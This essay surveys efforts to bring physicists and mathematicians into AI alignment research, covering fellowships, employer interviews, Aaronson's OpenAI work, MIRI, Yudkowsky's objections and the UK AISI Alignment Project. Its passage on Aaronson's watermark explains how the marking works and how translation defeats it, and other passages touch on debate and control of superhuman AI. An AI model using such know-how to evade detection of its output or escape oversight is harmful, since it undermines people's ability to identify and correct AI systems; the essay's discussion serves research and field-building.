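Kidd disagreed with tsvibt about the value of mentorship but accepted this point. He thought fellows shouldn't feel pushed to apply for competitive grants so early in their careers, and he wanted some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding to explore. He said he was working on something like this.

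In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency that goes some way toward this. It supports up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months and encourages them to take risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes", but it is for experienced researchers, not the newcomers Kidd discussed. One track takes people from adjacent fields, including recent PhDs who would otherwise do a postdoc, so Tahp might qualify after finishing a doctorate. Residents must still leave with a substantial body of work that others can review, though some have two years to produce it.

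### Too few people to supervise them

The Residency's focus on experience fits what employers had been telling MATS. For a report published in 2026, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said there were many talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even organizations with money hired very selectively, because a bad hire would waste supervision they couldn't spare. They looked for experienced people who could set their own research agenda and contribute right away. They gave the most weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications.

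This puts physicists from outside the field at a disadvantage, since nobody in AI safety can vouch for them. It also means a fellowship can be worth doing for the reference alone. But interviewees said three months was often too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

Employers still wanted iterators but didn't expect that to last. Most technical organizations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work. Organizations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools because they recognized badly designed generated code that juniors often accepted.

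Employers were coming to share part of Wentworth's view, that the field needs people who can open up new directions. But they wanted research judgment and experience, and didn't single out physics or applied mathematics. Their forecasts may also be wrong. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked.

The shortage of supervisors is a problem for Wentworth's plan too. Physicists who are new to alignment need someone to explain the hard parts, and the people who can do that are already busy. The separate community he proposes would have to teach itself or borrow mentors from the field he wants it to avoid.

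Experienced people from other professions could relieve some of the pressure. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and concludes that the field's appeals for outsiders have worked. Most of these professionals came forward after an earlier article on the subject, so they are probably keener than average. Not all of them can supervise alignment research as soon as they arrive.

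In 2024, however, yams and colleagues found that organizations often successfully hired research managers ("amplifiers") from outside, even when they had little background in AI safety. A commenter on Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the team's most important hire at the time, and yams estimated that each new manager makes room for 5 to 10 more empirical researchers ("iterators"). A mid-career research manager might therefore do more to get newcomers into jobs than another training program would.

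Kidd also wants more people to start organizations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he complains that grantmakers have slowed the growth of new organizations, sometimes on purpose, and that this discourages would-be founders. He criticizes a 2022 memo that warned against diluting the field's quality, noting that the leading AI companies went on to grow two- or threefold a year without apparent concern. This probably wouldn't reassure Wentworth, who thinks the field has already filled up with people working on the wrong problems.

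## What has happened when physicists and mathematicians were brought in?

Wentworth's evidence that physicists make progress on alignment is mostly his own experience working with them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has recruited and trained AI safety researchers in France, replied in the comments that the field had already more or less tested the idea and it hadn't worked. His examples were a well-known computer scientist who went to OpenAI and a recruiting drive among some of France's best young mathematicians.

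### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson had spent most of his career studying what quantum computers can and cannot do when OpenAI recruited him in 2022 for a two-year leave. Segerie thought Aaronson's work there had not really helped AI safety, because he had applied techniques from his old field to problems that suited them. Segerie admitted that this was perhaps only one case, but called it one of the most promising attempts.

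In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson recalled that the OpenAI team that hired him was most excited about debate, Bob's subject in Wentworth's story. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak but trustworthy verifier can check the claims of a far more powerful prover, and OpenAI wanted to know whether such theorems could help people force a superhuman AI to tell the truth. But the theorems only cover statements already in mathematical form, and nobody knows how to formalize a statement like "this AI will be nice". Aaronson suggested that formalizing such statements might be 90% of the problem.

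Aaronson's best-known result at OpenAI was a way to watermark AI-generated text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random. Aaronson's method replaces some of that randomness with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. The probabilities stay the same, so the writing gets no worse, but anyone with the key can identify the text with more than 99.9% confidence. OpenAI never deployed the method, partly because it feared losing customers, though Google DeepMind uses something very similar. A student can defeat it by asking for an essay in French and translating the answer with software.

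Colleagues in alignment told Aaronson that they wanted to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity and cared much less about students cheating on term papers. He answered that watermarking raises a deeper question about whether people can mark an AI so that they can always recognize its output. Even so, the watermark fits Segerie's description fairly well. This complicates Wentworth's view that familiar tools give people a way in, because Aaronson's tools did so but led him to a problem that Wentworth would probably not count as core.

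Aaronson's later work is closer to what Wentworth wants. In *Openness on OpenAI*, written in 2024 as his leave was ending, he called it a huge mistake to have mostly avoided the subject for 15 years and said he planned to move some of his academic work toward AI safety. He now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving for a group at the University of Texas at Austin. Among other questions, the group studies whether researchers can always explain a neural network's surprising behavior, a question that came from Paul Christiano, who helped formulate ELK.

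Suppose a network takes in 2n bits and outputs n numbers. If its weights are random, each number is about as likely to be negative as positive, so a given input makes all n negative with a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ possible inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should do this. A network with no such input would be a remarkable coincidence, and a welcome one if an all-negative output stood for a catastrophe. Christiano conjectured that every network with no such input has a short, easily checked proof that gives high confidence that the network is not just a random one.

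Aaronson doubts the conjecture, because a network might have the property for reasons nobody can untangle. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, worked out which random networks the question makes sense for. The estimate above requires the outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent. Aaronson and Dunbar proved that, in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, this holds exactly when the function each neuron computes averages to zero over normally distributed inputs.

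This result is modest and doesn't answer Christiano's question, but it is about explaining what networks do, which is much closer to ELK than watermarking is. Aaronson took about three years to reach this result, and someone already working on alignment supplied the question. He says his main difficulty is that nearly all recent progress in alignment has come from experiment, and he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute.

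Christiano is arguably a better example for Wentworth's argument than Aaronson. Aaronson, who taught Christiano at MIT, says Christiano then did a PhD in quantum computing at Berkeley while working part-time on AI safety, before switching to safety completely. Christiano had the technical depth, but he had also been thinking about AI safety for years before he left quantum computing. Neither man is a physicist, and Aaronson was much more senior than the postdocs Wentworth has in mind.

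### Olympiad medalists in France

Segerie's other example is from about 2022, when he was looking for talent mainly on the basis of intelligence. He organized the Von Neumann Symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. He aimed it at medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris, a small university that he thinks may have the world's highest concentration of future Nobel laureates.

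According to Segerie, the people who succeeded in the field in the long run were motivated, reasoned well about evidence, and were willing to share their work online, but they were not the top students. Many came from effective altruism or had read Yudkowsky's Sequences. Segerie now helps choose participants for ML4Good, a series of training camps that scores applicants on several indicators. He predicted that few people in a group of skilled physicists would care about alignment, and that those few would not do good work.

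He gave no figures for how many people attended and didn't say how he judged success. Everyone he invited was exceptionally good at mathematics, so they probably differed little in talent, and other traits would have predicted success better even if talent matters a great deal. The people he counted as successful may also have been those who fitted best into the existing field, which Wentworth thinks rewards the wrong research.

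Segerie expected the objection that his recruits were too young. They were too young at least to test Wentworth's proposal, because an olympiad medal shows ability at short, well-defined problems and Wentworth wants people with years of broader study. Another commenter, WCargo, who knew the French groups, said they had never tried to recruit PhD students. He also thought Segerie's picture of random physicists in a room was a little unfair, since Wentworth seemed to have met physicists with research experience who wanted to work on alignment.

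Segerie's observation about motivation still gives recruiters a reason to look for physicists who are already worried about AI. It also resembles aysja's view that the field lacks drive and judgment.

### MIRI's mathematicians and Yudkowsky's objection

MIRI had tried to interest mathematicians in alignment long before Wentworth wrote his post. A participant in a 2026 LessWrong discussion recalled that between about 2012 and 2014 MIRI often told people that alignment might look like a programming problem but was more of a math problem. Before MIRI gave up on its technical agenda, it tried to divide the subject into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy.

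In the same discussion, tsvibt added that alignment might look like a math problem but is more philosophical. A skeptic explained why this makes it hard for mathematicians to help. Agent foundations has involved proofs about computer programs from the beginning, and most questions about what programs in general will do are intractable. Other problems are too vague to start on. For example, theorists would like a way to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, but they first need to decide what properties such reasoning should have. Choosing a definition that is still relevant to AI takes a different skill from proving things about it.

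The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Wentworth that contributors mostly need PhD-level skills. She doesn't think they need to be physicists, and says strong mathematicians would be useful in her research. She also thinks MIRI suffered from neglecting existing research. People from established disciplines could help with that, because they know results that a small group of self-taught theorists might miss or spend years rediscovering.

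Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was more pessimistic about outsiders. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he complained, much as Wentworth did, that nearly everyone in AI safety picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish. But he didn't think that paying "legible geniuses" from other subjects $5 million each would fix this. He argued that such people have usually shown their talent in fields where they quickly learn whether a result is good, and that they may not do as well without that feedback. They also chose fields where others would recognize their talent, even if humanity needed it elsewhere. He expected that they would not know where the real difficulties lie, and that funders could not tell either unless he evaluated everything himself.

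Yudkowsky did concede that very talented people have a better chance than a "random bloke off the street", especially if they are in their twenties, interested, and have done the reading. Wentworth's recruits fit that description better than a famous professor does. He also imagined a world with better prospects than ours, in which half the people who would have become string theorists had gone into alignment instead and made real progress. So he didn't think physicists were the wrong people, but he doubted that money alone would turn them into alignment researchers.

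Supporters of hiring the best mathematicians are more willing to take risks. In one online debate, a supporter argued that alignment is close to existing mathematics and theoretical physics, and that the very best people might be more than a thousand times as productive as an average researcher. The supporter found it absurd that AI safety researchers might try out someone like Terence Tao and decide he wasn't a good fit. An opponent agreed that mathematical ability helps, but thought people overestimate how much. The opponent also pointed out that money can't easily buy talent, because each newcomer needs advice and evaluation from experienced researchers, who are scarce.

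Yudkowsky had a little more hope for separating two kinds of payment. Funders could credibly promise large rewards for work that turns out to be good, and separately pay people in advance if they seemed likely to do good work later. Funders could give the rewards without guessing who will succeed, but someone would still have to recognize good work, which he thought almost nobody could do. Physicists without secure jobs would depend on the advance payments, and funders would still have to guess who should get those.

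Physicists have changed direction for an urgent cause before. Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Teller helped persuade the US government to take the atomic bomb seriously when building one was still an unsolved problem. But nuclear physicists broadly knew how to approach that problem, whereas alignment researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like.

### The Alignment Project

The largest attempt to bring in outside experts began in July 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched a fund with money from other governments, companies and charities. AISI's official call, *The Alignment Project*, invited people from many fields who might never have considered alignment. The fund offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing resources and advice from alignment researchers.

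UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and chose 60. Total funding reached £27 million. The grantees work in fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

Two of them, the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, are studying a training method called Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Developers train AI systems with optimizers, programs that adjust a model step by step. It is hard to predict which of many possible models an optimizer will produce. The new method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers might be able to predict the result and steer training toward safer models. Two other grantees, the economists Dirk Bergemann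 and Stephen Morris, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

The physicists and economists in these projects have found somewhere to start, much as Wentworth predicts, but it is less clear that they have started on the core problems. Silverstein and Ganguli could make training more predictable and still not know which outcome to steer toward, or how to tell whether a model is honest. AISI also judged proposals partly on feasibility, which Wentworth might see as another incentive to choose easy problems. The grants are too recent to judge their results.

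The number of applications counts against Segerie's prediction that few outsiders would be interested, although some applicants were already in the field. UK AISI at first planned a second round for summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, had explained the reasoning behind the project in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving estimated that people have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, most of it on a handful of approaches. In such a young field, one idea from outside might make a big difference, as a few ideas did in making public-key cryptography possible. He thought experts needed well-posed problems in the language of their own disciplines and wanted the field to write these down. He acknowledged that all of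 the project's approaches might fail, but good evidence that alignment is very hard would still help governments decide what to do.

One risk for all such efforts is that scientists tend to do less influential work when they change subject. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues found this "pivot penalty" across fields, career stages, and levels of productivity. It also appeared in research on COVID-19, where scientists had an obvious reason to switch. The penalty seems to be growing.

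This is the best general evidence against expecting quick results from physicists, and it fits with Aaronson's slow start. But it describes typical researchers, and Wentworth might accept many disappointing recruits if one of them found a new way into the core problems. The study also can't show that training newcomers works better. Recent graduates with no previous research have no subject to move away from, so the study doesn't compare them with physicists who switch.

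### Singular learning theory and the dispute over a separate community

Singular learning theory, one of the subjects at ILIAD, is among the clearest cases of mathematicians applying their own tools to alignment. It uses algebraic geometry to study how a model's internal structure depends on the data it learned from. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post to apply it to alignment, and became head of research at Timaeus, an organization devoted to this work. Physicists have similarly contributed to interpretability, for instance by adapting renormalization, a field theory method for describing a system at different scales.

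Irving counts these approaches among the many bets on understanding what happens inside a model, and none has yet given researchers a reliable way to align a very capable one. But they have attracted serious support. Irving, Murfet and others founded a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, that combines Timaeus with much of AISI's alignment team. It aims to give people more confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that the result will be safe. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving and is hiring both theorists and people who run experiments.

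That is quite different from the mostly separate community that Wentworth proposed. Kosoy also wants theorists to have their own community, but one that keeps engaging with the rest of AI safety. Her criticism of MIRI suggests why, since a group that ignores other people's research can easily miss something important.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of ILIAD's organizers, was flattered that Wentworth praised the conference but uncomfortable at seeing it used in what he called an "alignment culture war". He agrees that mathematical research on alignment is neglected and may be crucial. But he thinks it could come too late or fail entirely while more practical methods succeed, and that any theory that works will eventually have to deal with ordinary AI systems. He found Wentworth's dismissal of mainstream research unfair and uninformed, and feared it would make theory harder to promote.

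He also passed on a comment from the researcher Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach himself. Shai argued that critics should demonstrate their ideas in a concrete model or experiment, partly because this shows them whether they are fooling themselves. He warned them not to settle into being an "outsider who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff".

Others thought Wentworth's worry was justified. One commenter replied to Oldenziel that experimental work is valuable but already gets far more attention than theory, so an extra researcher is worth more on the theoretical side. As experimental work comes to dominate the field, theorists may find it harder to attract people and money. Another commenter complained that tens or hundreds of newcomers had listened to explanations of the main obstacles to alignment and then done research that ignored those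 obstacles.

Events since then favor a compromise. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a group of theorists said they were joining Resolution because many people there share their love of theory, but that they did not endorse everything it does. They were particularly concerned that research on automating alignment work could make AI more capable in general and leave less time to solve the problem. Theorists can evidently keep their own priorities inside a larger organization, at least at first. If most of this group have moved to experimental projects in a few years, Wentworth's case for separation will look stronger.

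### Mathematicians after AI's successes in 2026

By 2026 recruiters had a new reason to think mathematicians might listen. An academic mathematician wrote on LessWrong that colleagues were alarmed by almost daily news of amateurs asking AI models to prove important theorems and getting correct proofs. A year earlier, colleagues had only stared in disbelief when the mathematician tried to explain the danger of superintelligence. They still did, but some now also asked what they should do.

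The mathematician had persuaded about 20 friends and colleagues that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5%. But some leading researchers were taking jobs at OpenAI without, in the mathematician's view, having thought about the risk of extinction for even five minutes. The post was mainly meant to discourage this, and its author considered recruiting mathematicians to alignment much harder. There were a few examples of mathematicians and physicists moving into safety, though. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, had reportedly left academia for safety work at OpenAI. One participant in the discussion was leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics for AI safety, and is close to the kind of recruit Wentworth described.

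The mathematician Lionel Levine has tried to give such people something to work on. While he was writing an introduction to AI safety for mathematicians, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems under eight research agendas, which he posted online. This is close to what Irving asked the field to do, and it could help theorists like Aaronson, who is looking for problems. However, tsvibt doubted that anyone can simply point newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter, and suggested that mathematicians might do more good by working on increasing human intelligence.

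People in the discussion disagreed about how valuable mathematical skill is now. One participant argued that AI had made it more valuable, because the biggest results so far had come from strong professionals who knew what to ask the models to prove. Another thought controlling AI would require a mathematical theory of minds, which made this the most important time in history to be a mathematician. A third replied that mathematics had so far mostly helped companies build more capable AI. This person thought studying it was good preparation for alignment research but should not take up most of someone's training.

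Resolution makes a different argument for theory. It expects that researchers with a principled approach can hand over more of the work to AI, because they have better ways to decide which directions to pursue.

AI's progress also weakens one of Wentworth's reasons for choosing physicists, namely their wide knowledge of applied mathematics. A computer science graduate can now ask an AI model for tools from almost any branch of mathematics. But the graduate still has to notice when a neat result leaves out the hard part of the problem, and physicists may be better at this after years of building simplified models and checking them against experiment. Nobody has compared the two groups when both have the same AI tools.
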